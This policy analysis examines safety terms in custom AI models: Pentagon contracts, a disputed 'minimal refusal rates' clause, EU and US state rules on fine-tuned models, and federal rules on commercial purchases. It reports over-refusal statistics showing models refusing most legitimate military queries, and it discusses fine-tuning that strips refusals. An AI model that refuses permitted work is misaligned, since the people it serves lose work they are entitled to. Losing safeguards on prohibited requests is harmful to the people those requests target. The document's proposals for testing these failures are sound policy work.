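Use limits are the hardest case because a developer can set them without being able to see whether anyone follows them. Anthropic heard about one military operation indirectly. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it while talking to a software company that supplied the Pentagon. The district court noted that the record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael cited the episode in his memo as evidence of hostility. A developer with a duty to follow up on how its model is used would have to ask this kind of question, so the contract should name an official who will answer it and protect the developer from retaliation for asking.

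Exceptions to a limit cause a similar problem. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted a say in operational decisions, and it offered contract language to rule this out. Either way, a company that can't see an operation would struggle to judge whether to approve an exception during it. The two sides should agree on exceptions before the model is delivered and write them precisely enough that an officer can apply them without calling the supplier.

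## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and the clause on refusal rates

In 2025, OpenAI entered the same kind of agreement as Anthropic to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon. A version of OpenAI's contract that became public in September 2026 includes a clause calling for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the final contract doesn't contain that clause. Even if they are right, the request matters because a client can want fewer refusals for good or bad reasons, and a single refusal rate doesn't show which.

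### The four prototype agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop AI agents for military, intelligence and office work. A month earlier, The American Bazaar (2025) had reported that OpenAI was offering the government custom models for national security "on a limited basis".

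The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it signed OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, according to HigherGov, a database of government purchases. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had raised the recorded value by one dollar and extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027.

OpenAI's award is an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, other transactions are exempt from that regulation and from the main law on competition for contracts, but not from the law protecting the integrity of the bidding process. Such an agreement can also provide for a follow-on production contract that the company won't have to compete for (Department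 of Defense, 2023).

Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply either. Under a standard contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later. Under an other transaction agreement, it has only the dispute procedure and remedies it negotiated. If OpenAI wanted the right to stop a particular use during a dispute, it would need to get that in writing.

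The parties also settle audit terms in the agreement, but audits mainly concern money. The Department of Defense (2017) covers them in its guide to prototype agreements alongside accounting systems and allowable costs. A financial audit could be complete without showing whether a tuned model still refuses dangerous requests.

### What the developers could learn about military use

The news outlet The Intercept sued for the contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal group, and obtained more than 400 pages. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes terms that appear in all four agreements:

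| Term | What it could tell the developer |
|---|---|
| Shared test sets for military tasks | Which tasks matter to the client and which answers it considers correct |
| Briefings on missions and threats | Who will use the model, and what a mistake could cost |
| Tabletop exercises, in which company staff and officials act out scenarios | How officers might use the model under pressure |
| Risk forecasting | Which dangers the next models may bring; here the companies inform the Pentagon |

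A developer with this information could test a tuned model on the Pentagon's own questions before delivery. The Pentagon should withhold some of the questions so that the developer can't train on them. But the agreements list the test sets and briefings as things the companies *could* receive, so a company might get much less.

These terms also show more about planned use than actual use. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

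Risk forecasting is the closest thing to a safety test in the published terms, but forecasting the risks of future models can't replace testing the model the Pentagon receives. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, also objects that forecasting lets companies judge the risks of their own products. The Intercept does not report any pass mark, duty to retest, or right for outsiders to inspect the models, though the government blacked out much of the text.

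An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated February 27, 2026 allows OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including in the commands that run operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but that may not mean much, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

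The Pentagon has been just as vague about its own tests. In August 2025, DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reported that officials wouldn't explain how they had vetted the four companies' models, beyond saying they would assess risks during the prototype work. Using a prototype to find out what a model gets wrong is reasonable, but Khlaaf warned that the experiments carry their own risks. For example, if the Pentagon fine-tunes a model on sensitive data, an outsider may be able to extract some of those data from its answers.

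### The disputed clause

In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found the request for "minimal refusal rates" in an updated contract labelled P00003. OpenAI and the government also signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that they agreed to an expanded version P00003 that day.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the version with the clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

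OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI had rejected the language and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also said The Intercept had received a draft by mistake.

Evans's account supports the claim that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI agreed. The February 6 signatures can't settle that question, because a draft and a final contract could both carry the label P00003. The lawyer's first answer is evidence against OpenAI, but the lawyer may have relied on the same misfiled document. The Pentagon could resolve this by releasing the matching passage of the signed contract, which is unlikely to expose a military secret because the disputed wording is already public.

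Before the clause came to light, OpenAI had said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 28, 2026) that it would not supply models without safety training or remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. This promise fits Evans's account, but it doesn't rule out a very low refusal rate. Amazon's adjusted Nova model, for instance, kept some of its refusals but refused far less than the standard model.

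### Repairing a model or removing a safeguard

The innocent explanation for the clause is that ordinary models refuse too much lawful military work. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested this with 221 legitimate queries written by US Army veterans. These are the results for six of the 31 public models they tested:

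| Model | Answered | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |

"Other" covers evasive answers, missing knowledge and blank replies. Blank replies made up 12.8 points of Claude's total, and the researchers think filters outside the model probably caused them.

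The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so GPT 5.2 would refuse fewer than 95 percent of a typical officer's requests. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and has an interest in showing that general ones fall short. Even so, the results make the Pentagon's request easier to understand. Soldiers may need to know how terrorists operate to defend against them, and a model that refuses every such question is not much use for that work.

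Training on military data may not be enough to make a model refuse fewer military queries. EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter model, tuned for military work, refused 96.7 percent of the veterans' queries, almost the same as the 97.0 percent for its starting model. A developer that wants fewer refusals may therefore have to train the model specifically to refuse less, which is the kind of training most likely to weaken its other refusals.

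FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models to refuse nothing, arguing that a model must never refuse a soldier's legitimate query. Commanders and military lawyers also have access to the orders and intelligence that determine whether an attack is lawful, and a model doesn't, which is a reason to leave that judgement to them. But some requests are suspect whatever the context, such as an employee asking for a list of Americans who attended a protest, based on location data bought from a phone app. Only a refusal or a filter would stop the model from producing that list.

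Testing only lawful queries can't separate a repair from the removal of a safeguard, because the refusal rate falls in both cases. The developer also needs a set of requests that the model should refuse, and it should test the starting model and the custom model on both sets. A standard measure of how well a model separates the two kinds of request is

D = z(r₁) − z(r₂)

Here r₁ is the refusal rate on prohibited requests and r₂ is the rate on lawful ones. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. If a model simply becomes more willing to answer everything, both rates fall and D stays about the same. If it gets better at telling the two kinds of request apart, D rises. Some invented figures show the difference:

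| Model | Lawful requests refused | Prohibited requests refused | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95% | 99% | 0.68 |
| Repaired model | 10% | 97% | 3.16 |
| Model with weaker safeguards | 10% | 27% | 0.67 |

Both custom models would satisfy a client that measured only lawful requests, but the second would answer almost three-quarters of the prohibited ones. D isn't enough by itself either, because the repaired model fails on 3 percent of prohibited requests, three times the starting model's rate. The contract should therefore also set a maximum for that rate. A set of 221 prohibited requests would be too small to check it, because if the starting model fails on 1 percent, the test would reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose to about 6 percent.

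The two sets should use similar vocabulary, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing anything that mentions a bomb. The tester should also run the model with and without its outside filters to show whether any change comes from the weights or the filters.

The hardest part is deciding which requests belong in the prohibited set. OpenAI's published limits are a good start, because they rule out domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Military lawyers outside the project could review borderline cases, so that neither the sales team nor the unit that wants the model has the final word. Monitoring is also needed, because even a good set of single requests would miss an employee who splits a surveillance project into fifty harmless-looking questions.

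### Whether contracts can do the work of regulation

OpenAI says it has kept the ability to monitor use, which Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks allows all lawful uses, but the company runs the model in the cloud, updates the classifiers that check its use and keeps security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI says these arrangements let it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. If so, OpenAI could also take on duties to monitor the model and report incidents.

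Tillipman agrees that these technical controls may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because they can stop a forbidden use before it happens. But she asks which term takes precedence if OpenAI's software blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful. If the signed contract contains a clause requiring minimal refusals, it would strengthen the Pentagon's position in such a dispute.

She objects more broadly to what she calls "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it without asking anyone else. OpenAI's limits also rely heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets first and often alone. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. That protects against changes to the rules, but the government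 could still reinterpret the existing ones.

The surveillance clause shows the strengths and weaknesses of contracts. Within days of public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Congress would almost certainly have taken longer. But Tillipman notes that the word "intentionally" may allow the system to gather information about Americans as a by-product of another task. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract, which wouldn't undo the surveillance.

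Outsiders also can't check terms they haven't seen. In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had published only snippets of its deal. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. In a July letter, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked for the full terms of all eight. She also asked how the Pentagon validates targeting information from AI and how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models.

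Contracts are still the best place for detailed requirements, because a test for a model that translates intercepted messages would make little sense for one that plans supply routes. But the people most likely to suffer from a bad military model don't negotiate its contract. A law could require both refusal tests for every custom military model and require that the results go to an inspector general or a congressional committee. Each contract would still set the questions and pass marks. This would also settle disputes like the one over P00003 without a newspaper lawsuit.

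### The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok

On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, which already offered Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Most of the expected work is routine, such as personnel, logistics and contracting documents. ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data in its own environment, and OpenAI doesn't train its models on that data.

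It's unclear whether ChatGPT Mil is a bespoke fine-tune. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) says work on the version began in February, and the Pentagon calls it "tailored to warfighter needs". But the features the article lists are chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are saved assistants with their own instructions. OpenAI could provide all of these without changing the model's weights, so the Pentagon may have bought a general model in a more secure setting. In that case, OpenAI's existing test results would still apply to the model's weights.

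The safeguards are equally hard to judge. When OpenAI announced the project in February, Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reported that the models on the platform would have safeguards to "support all lawful uses". That could mean blocking unlawful requests, refusing fewer lawful ones, or both. OpenAI could show which by testing ChatGPT Mil and the ordinary version on the same lawful and prohibited requests. Because the platform has so many users, the prohibited requests should include some that an ordinary office worker might try, such as looking up a colleague's medical records.

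## European and US state rules on modified models

Laws on advanced AI apply whether or not a client asks for safety terms in its contract. The European Union's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois all cover fine-tuning, but they measure it mainly by computing power, and an ordinary client's fine-tune uses a negligible amount. Developers that tune their own models have more duties, although they can decide most of what to test.

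### The one-third rule

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. A provider must normally document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

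Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but no article specifies how much fine-tuning that takes. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

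Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, they use a third of a fixed threshold. For an original model with systemic risk, the threshold is the Act's 10²⁵ operations, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other model, the threshold is the 10²³ operations that the Commission's guidelines use to identify general-purpose models, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²².

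For many large language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (roughly, weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model trains on. Suppose a bank downloads a model with 100 billion parameters and tunes it on 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The bank uses

C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

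If the original training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is

5 × 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

To reach the threshold, the bank would have to train on 28 trillion tokens, about 2.8 million times as many as it used. Even the lower fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is more than 500,000 times the compute the bank used. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes more compute because the model generates the answers it learns from, but a job a thousand times as large as the bank's would still be 2,800 times too small.

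### What a compute test catches and misses

The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model noticeably and to involve a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright policy and the data summary. It also thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will affect systemic risk. It made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would treat models of different sizes unequally.

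The Commission says few modifications reach the threshold today, but it expects more will as companies spend more compute on them. A spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations.

Compute also has a practical advantage over safety tests, because a company can estimate it before training starts and the estimate doesn't depend on which prompts a tester chooses.

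However, compute is a poor guide to both safety and new abilities. Even a small fine-tune on everyday instructions can weaken refusals. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of ways to improve a finished model, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some of these methods involve no fine-tuning.

The European Commission could still act on a small fine-tune, because the legal test is whether the model changed significantly and the one-third threshold is only indicative. Removing a leading model's refusals to help with weapons would arguably change its systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they are not legally binding, though they will guide enforcement. But a bank whose fine-tune is millions of times below the threshold will reasonably conclude that it has no duties as a model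 provider.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem by itself. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document its changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. It has to evaluate the model and reduce its risks only if the original model has systemic risk. Otherwise, the bank would have to publish a summary of its 20,000 training examples but would not have to test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. A small fine-tune mainly needs a retest, which costs far less than the full set of provider duties.

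### When the developer tunes its own model

The one-third rule applies only to outsiders. If the original provider fine-tunes its model, or someone else does so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as the same model, even years after release. A developer that fine-tunes its own model for a client therefore remains responsible for the result, however little compute the work takes.

| Situation | Provider of the tuned model |
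|---|---|
| A developer tunes its own model for a client | The developer |
| A client tunes the model through the developer's hosted tool | Depends on the case; control of the weights is an important factor |
| A client tunes downloaded weights with less than a third of the original compute | The client normally doesn't become a provider |
| A client tunes downloaded weights with more than a third of the original compute | The client |
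| A client has a general-purpose model developed for it and markets it under its own name | The client |

Some bespoke projects fit more than one row. In a Mistral Forge project, for example, the client makes the final decisions and may hold the weights. If the client sells the model to others, each company could plausibly claim that the other is the provider. Their contract should specify who will do the testing and documentation, though it can't override the Act.

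The Commission counts copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as placing it on the market, so the rules can cover even a private version installed in one bank's data centre. A developer can't avoid the systemic-risk category by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, or presumably by arguing that only a few vetted employees can use it.

The developer must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life. For a model with systemic risk, it must also assess the risks continuously, and the Commission's guidelines suggest more thorough measures before key decisions. Delivering a version that refuses fewer requests looks like such a decision. But the guidelines don't require separate tests for each client's version, so a developer with a hundred clients could argue that one general assessment covers them all.

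The definition of systemic risk covers effects that can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on a model, so it also leaves out many harms that matter to a single client. A custom model that recommends wrong doses to one hospital's nurses could kill patients without posing a systemic risk under that definition.

Treating every version as the same model can delay the duties. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2, 2025, and the Commission applies that deadline throughout a model's life. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so a version it tuned for a client in late 2026 would apparently also have the 2027 deadline.

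Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about newer models, evaluate them itself, request recalls and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Without any change to the law, officials could use the evaluation power to compare a bespoke version with its starting model, which would reveal any refusals lost in fine-tuning.

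### High-risk uses and the military exclusion

Other rules in the AI Act depend on what a customer does with an AI system (a model and the software built around it), regardless of compute. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes over the provider's duties for it. High-risk purposes include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants.

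Suppose a bank buys an AI system for summarising documents and later uses it to score loan applicants. The bank would need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and evidence of accuracy, even if it had changed only the system prompt. The original provider would normally have to give the bank the information and technical access it needs, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

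This rule suits bespoke work better than the one-third rule because it depends on the end use, but a developer could reduce its duties by selling less of the finished product. A developer that builds a complete loan-scoring system and sells it under its own name is the provider of a high-risk system from the start. If it supplies only a tuned model and a bank builds the rest, those duties probably fall on the bank, even when the developer knows exactly what the bank plans to do.

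The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that the package had entered into force. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, stand-alone systems such as loan scoring now have until December 2, 2027, and systems embedded in products have until August 2, 2028. The delay was meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards and guidance they need to comply. Until the December 2027 date, a bank that turns a general assistant into a loan scorer has no high-risk duties under the Act.

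Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that a company or government supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". A bespoke military system for choosing targets would not need any of the Act's tests, although its errors could do far more harm than those of a loan-scoring system. If the police later used the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply.

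The exclusion refers to AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. A model that a developer also sells to civilian customers still has to meet the rules for general-purpose models. It is less clear whether those rules cover custom weights that the developer delivers only to a defence ministry.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

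All three laws add the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that this later work could push a model over the threshold. One client's order would almost never do so. The bank's 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, for example, are 0.000006 percent of the threshold.

A bank that tunes someone else's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer in California. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. New York's law has the same wording.

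Illinois's definition is less clear about whose compute counts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold. An Illinois Senate amendment would have made an unaffiliated modifier, instead of the original developer, responsible for the modified version if the modifier met the definition. The enacted law lacks this provision. A court could in theory add the compute from the original training run to that of a bank's small fine-tune, but that would make many ordinary businesses frontier developers, which legislators probably did not want.

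The disclosure rules matter more for bespoke models. In all three states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so supplying it to a single client counts. A trial doesn't count if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

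| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Adds later fine-tuning to the compute total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires a new report for a substantially modified version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
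| Requires an independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |

None of the laws defines "substantially modified", so developers largely decide for themselves whether their bespoke models need new disclosure. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. A developer that measured modification by compute would almost never have to report on a client's version, while one that counted any marked drop in how often the model refuses requests might have to report on many.

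Regulators have some ways to narrow that choice. New York's financial regulator can make rules about further reporting, according to Cooley, and it could use that power to specify when a loss of refusals counts. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions by January 1, 2027, but "substantially modified" is not one of them.

Illinois's audits could also help, because auditors could check whether the developer applied its own criteria to each client's version. Auditors must have access to the unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on what they find. But if the developer's criteria are weak, it could follow them and still never report a dangerous fine-tune.

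Even when a report is due, large developers have to summarise only their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident kills or badly injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with certain weapons, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A chemistry model that became much better at designing toxic molecules might be covered if it were also a frontier model, but a bank's unfair loan decisions would not be.

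Custom government models again receive lighter treatment. The three laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and developers can redact their reports to protect national security. A public report on a frontier model for the Pentagon might therefore contain little about how the model differs from the commercial version.

Earlier proposals would have covered more modified models. New York's original act covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a larger one. It also required annual audits and banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped all three provisions.

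California's SB 1047 would have given fine-tuned versions of covered models their own compute threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of the bill that listed the removal of safeguards as a kind of modification. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

### Whether modifiers should have duties of their own

Williams and colleagues see advantages in regulating the companies that modify models. A regulator could act directly against a company that made a model dangerous, instead of waiting for the original developer to intervene. Honest companies would learn what they had to check. Even a simple register would show regulators who modifies models and why, which would help them decide whether stricter rules were necessary.

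Their main objection is the number and variety of companies involved. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Small firms might leave the market or ignore rules they couldn't afford to follow, and regulators would struggle to check them all. A company that tunes a model through a hosted tool may also lack the access it needs to find and repair the damage.

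They therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance, under which original developers would tell modifiers which changes are risky and suggest tests, and modifiers would update the documentation and report incidents. Any law on original developers should also make them consider how others might modify their models. For example, a developer could test how dangerous a model becomes after fine-tuning and leave a safety margin for further improvements. Governments would meanwhile monitor harm from modified models and regulate modifiers directly if these measures proved insufficient.

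This approach has drawbacks, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that fears liability might ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods to monitor them. The developer also has little control over weights it has already published. Governments could rely on ordinary negligence law, but people harmed by a model may struggle to prove what its developer did wrong. EU product liability law also raises questions about who made the product.

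If governments do regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues suggest three questions to decide which ones:

1. Does the law already cover the original model?
2. Did the modifier knowingly or intentionally change its safeguards in a significant way?
3. Does the modifier have other reasons to think that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large improvement in a dangerous field?

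The law would apply to a modifier if the answer was yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. The modifier would then have to register and show that the risk remained acceptable. To show this, it could demonstrate that the original safety case still held or add protections such as a restricted environment.

### Applying the argument to bespoke models

Most objections to regulating those who modify models are much weaker for bespoke fine-tunes, because the developer already has the staff and information it needs and can refuse the job. Requiring it to test each version only makes an existing duty more specific and doesn't bring thousands of small businesses under a new law.

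The objections still matter for specialists, such as EdgeRunner AI, that tune other companies' models. Such a firm may know the client's field better than the original developer but have no access to the developer's safety data. It might need to buy tests from the developer or an outside evaluator.

The three questions could also help decide which bespoke models need extra duties, whoever tunes them. Assuming that the law covers the starting model, they would sort some of the earlier examples like this:

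| Custom model | Safeguards knowingly changed? | Other reason to expect an unacceptable risk? | Extra duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that only sorts insurance claims | No | No | No |
| Claude Gov, with fewer refusals on classified material | Yes | Not needed | Yes, if the change is significant |
| Drug-discovery model | Perhaps not | Yes, if it became much better at finding toxic molecules | Possibly |
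| Staff assistant that lost its refusals through ordinary tuning | Only if someone tested it | Perhaps not | Probably not |

These results are more sensible than those of the one-third rule, which would treat all four modifications as too small to matter if an outsider had made them. The drug-discovery model's capabilities could justify extra duties even if it still refused every request on a standard safety test.

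The staff assistant example shows a flaw in the second question. A developer could avoid extra duties by never retesting the model, because it wouldn't know that the model's safeguards had changed. A basic retest of every bespoke version would fix this and show which models need closer examination.

Allowing a restricted environment to count as a protection also suits bespoke work, because the developer gets credit for limiting access to a small group of vetted users. The developer should lose that credit once the restriction ends.

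Williams and colleagues also warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company is not allowed to do. The European guidelines largely prevent this, because tuning on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own work. The state laws may not prevent it. They count affiliates' revenue toward a developer's total, but California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that the company itself used, so a subsidiary that only tuned its parent's models for clients might never have to publish a report. Legislators could close this gap by making the original developer responsible for any version that an affiliate produces.

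## The C-130J aircraft and the line between commercial and custom purchases

The state AI laws let developers decide when they have "substantially modified" a model. US government purchasing rules define a similar threshold more precisely. An agency can buy a product under lighter rules if the public or companies also use that type of product, even if the agency asks for small changes. If the changes go too far, the seller may have to reveal its costs and accept closer inspection. In 1995 the Air Force began buying the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, as a commercial item, and the Pentagon's Inspector General later found that the Air Force had no justification for this.

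### Where a modified product stops being commercial

The Trump administration is rewriting the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard rules for federal contracts. Agencies began using the new text in 2025 through temporary "deviations", which remain in use while officials turn the text into permanent rules. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), officials formally proposed the parts on commercial purchases and negotiated contracts on September 18, 2026. The Pentagon has used the new text on negotiated contracts since March 16, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026).

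The definitions are in Part 2 of the *FAR Overhaul* text. An off-the-shelf item is one that the seller offers to the government without modification, in the form it sells in large quantities to other customers. "Commercial product" is a wider category. It covers any product of a type that the public or companies customarily use, if the seller has sold it or offered it for sale to the public. A modified product can still qualify in two ways:

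- The modification is of a type customarily available in the commercial marketplace.
- The modification is unusual in that marketplace and meets a federal need, but is minor, meaning that it doesn't "significantly alter the function or essential physical characteristics" of the product.

The size limit applies only to unusual changes. If truck makers routinely fit refrigerated bodies for grocers, a refrigerated truck ordered by the Army still counts as commercial, however much the work costs. If the Army orders armour plating that only an army wants, the truck counts as commercial only if that change is minor.

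An older version of the *Federal Acquisition Regulation* defined a minor modification as one that left the product's "nongovernmental function" largely unchanged. It also listed the value and size of the modification, compared with the final product, as factors to consider. The new text drops both points. The Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018) noted many challenges to the phrase "of a type" and to claims that a modification was minor.

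### What changes across the line

The light rules make sense when a market has already tested the product. If thousands of firms buy the same truck, their choices are evidence of its price and quality, and an agency learns little by auditing the factory. Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, on commercial purchases, relies on that evidence:

| | Commercial purchase | Negotiated custom purchase |
|---|---|---|
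| Evidence for the price | Competing offers where possible; normally no certified cost data | In certain cases, cost data that the seller certifies as accurate, complete and current |
| Accounting | Federal Cost Accounting Standards normally don't apply | The standards can apply |
| Access to records | The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, can examine records unless the agency waives this right | Pentagon officials can also examine the records behind a contractor's proposed rates |
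| Checks before delivery | The seller's own quality system, as far as practicable | The government can inspect and test the product itself |

Under Part 12, an agency buying software also normally accepts the licence that the seller gives the public, and generally can't require technical information that the public doesn't get. For an AI model, that information could include the results of safety tests on a version made for one client.

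Commercial status matters less for cybersecurity. Part 12 lists a clause on basic protection of contractors' computer systems, so a commercial supplier can't assume it is exempt. The Pentagon also runs the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, whose levels depend on the sensitivity of the government information a contractor handles. A developer that sells a general model may handle none, but one that tunes a model on an agency's files could handle a lot. Kyzer (2026), in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, writes that contractors still struggle to find out what information they must protect and who is responsible for identifying it. These rules protect data from theft and don't cover whether a model gives dangerous answers.

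The rewrite also pushes agencies towards the light rules. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes a proposed order of preference in which officials must consider commercial products first and custom ones last.

### How a military transport became a commercial item

The C-130J carries troops and equipment into hostile areas and drops them by parachute. Lockheed Martin started the project on its own initiative as an upgrade of the C-130H. According to Streeter's *Air Force leaders support C-130J program*, the Air Force later stressed that the company had spent more than $1 billion of its own money to develop the aircraft for the commercial market.

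The Air Force ordered its first two C-130Js in 1995 by amending a contract for the older model. That September, its contracting officer decided the aircraft was a commercial item and would meet the government's needs with minor modifications, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of Defense Contract Management Agency Support of the C-130J Aircraft Program* (2009). The Air Force later contracted for 117 aircraft for itself, the Marine Corps and the Coast Guard, at a cost of $7.5 billion through 2008.

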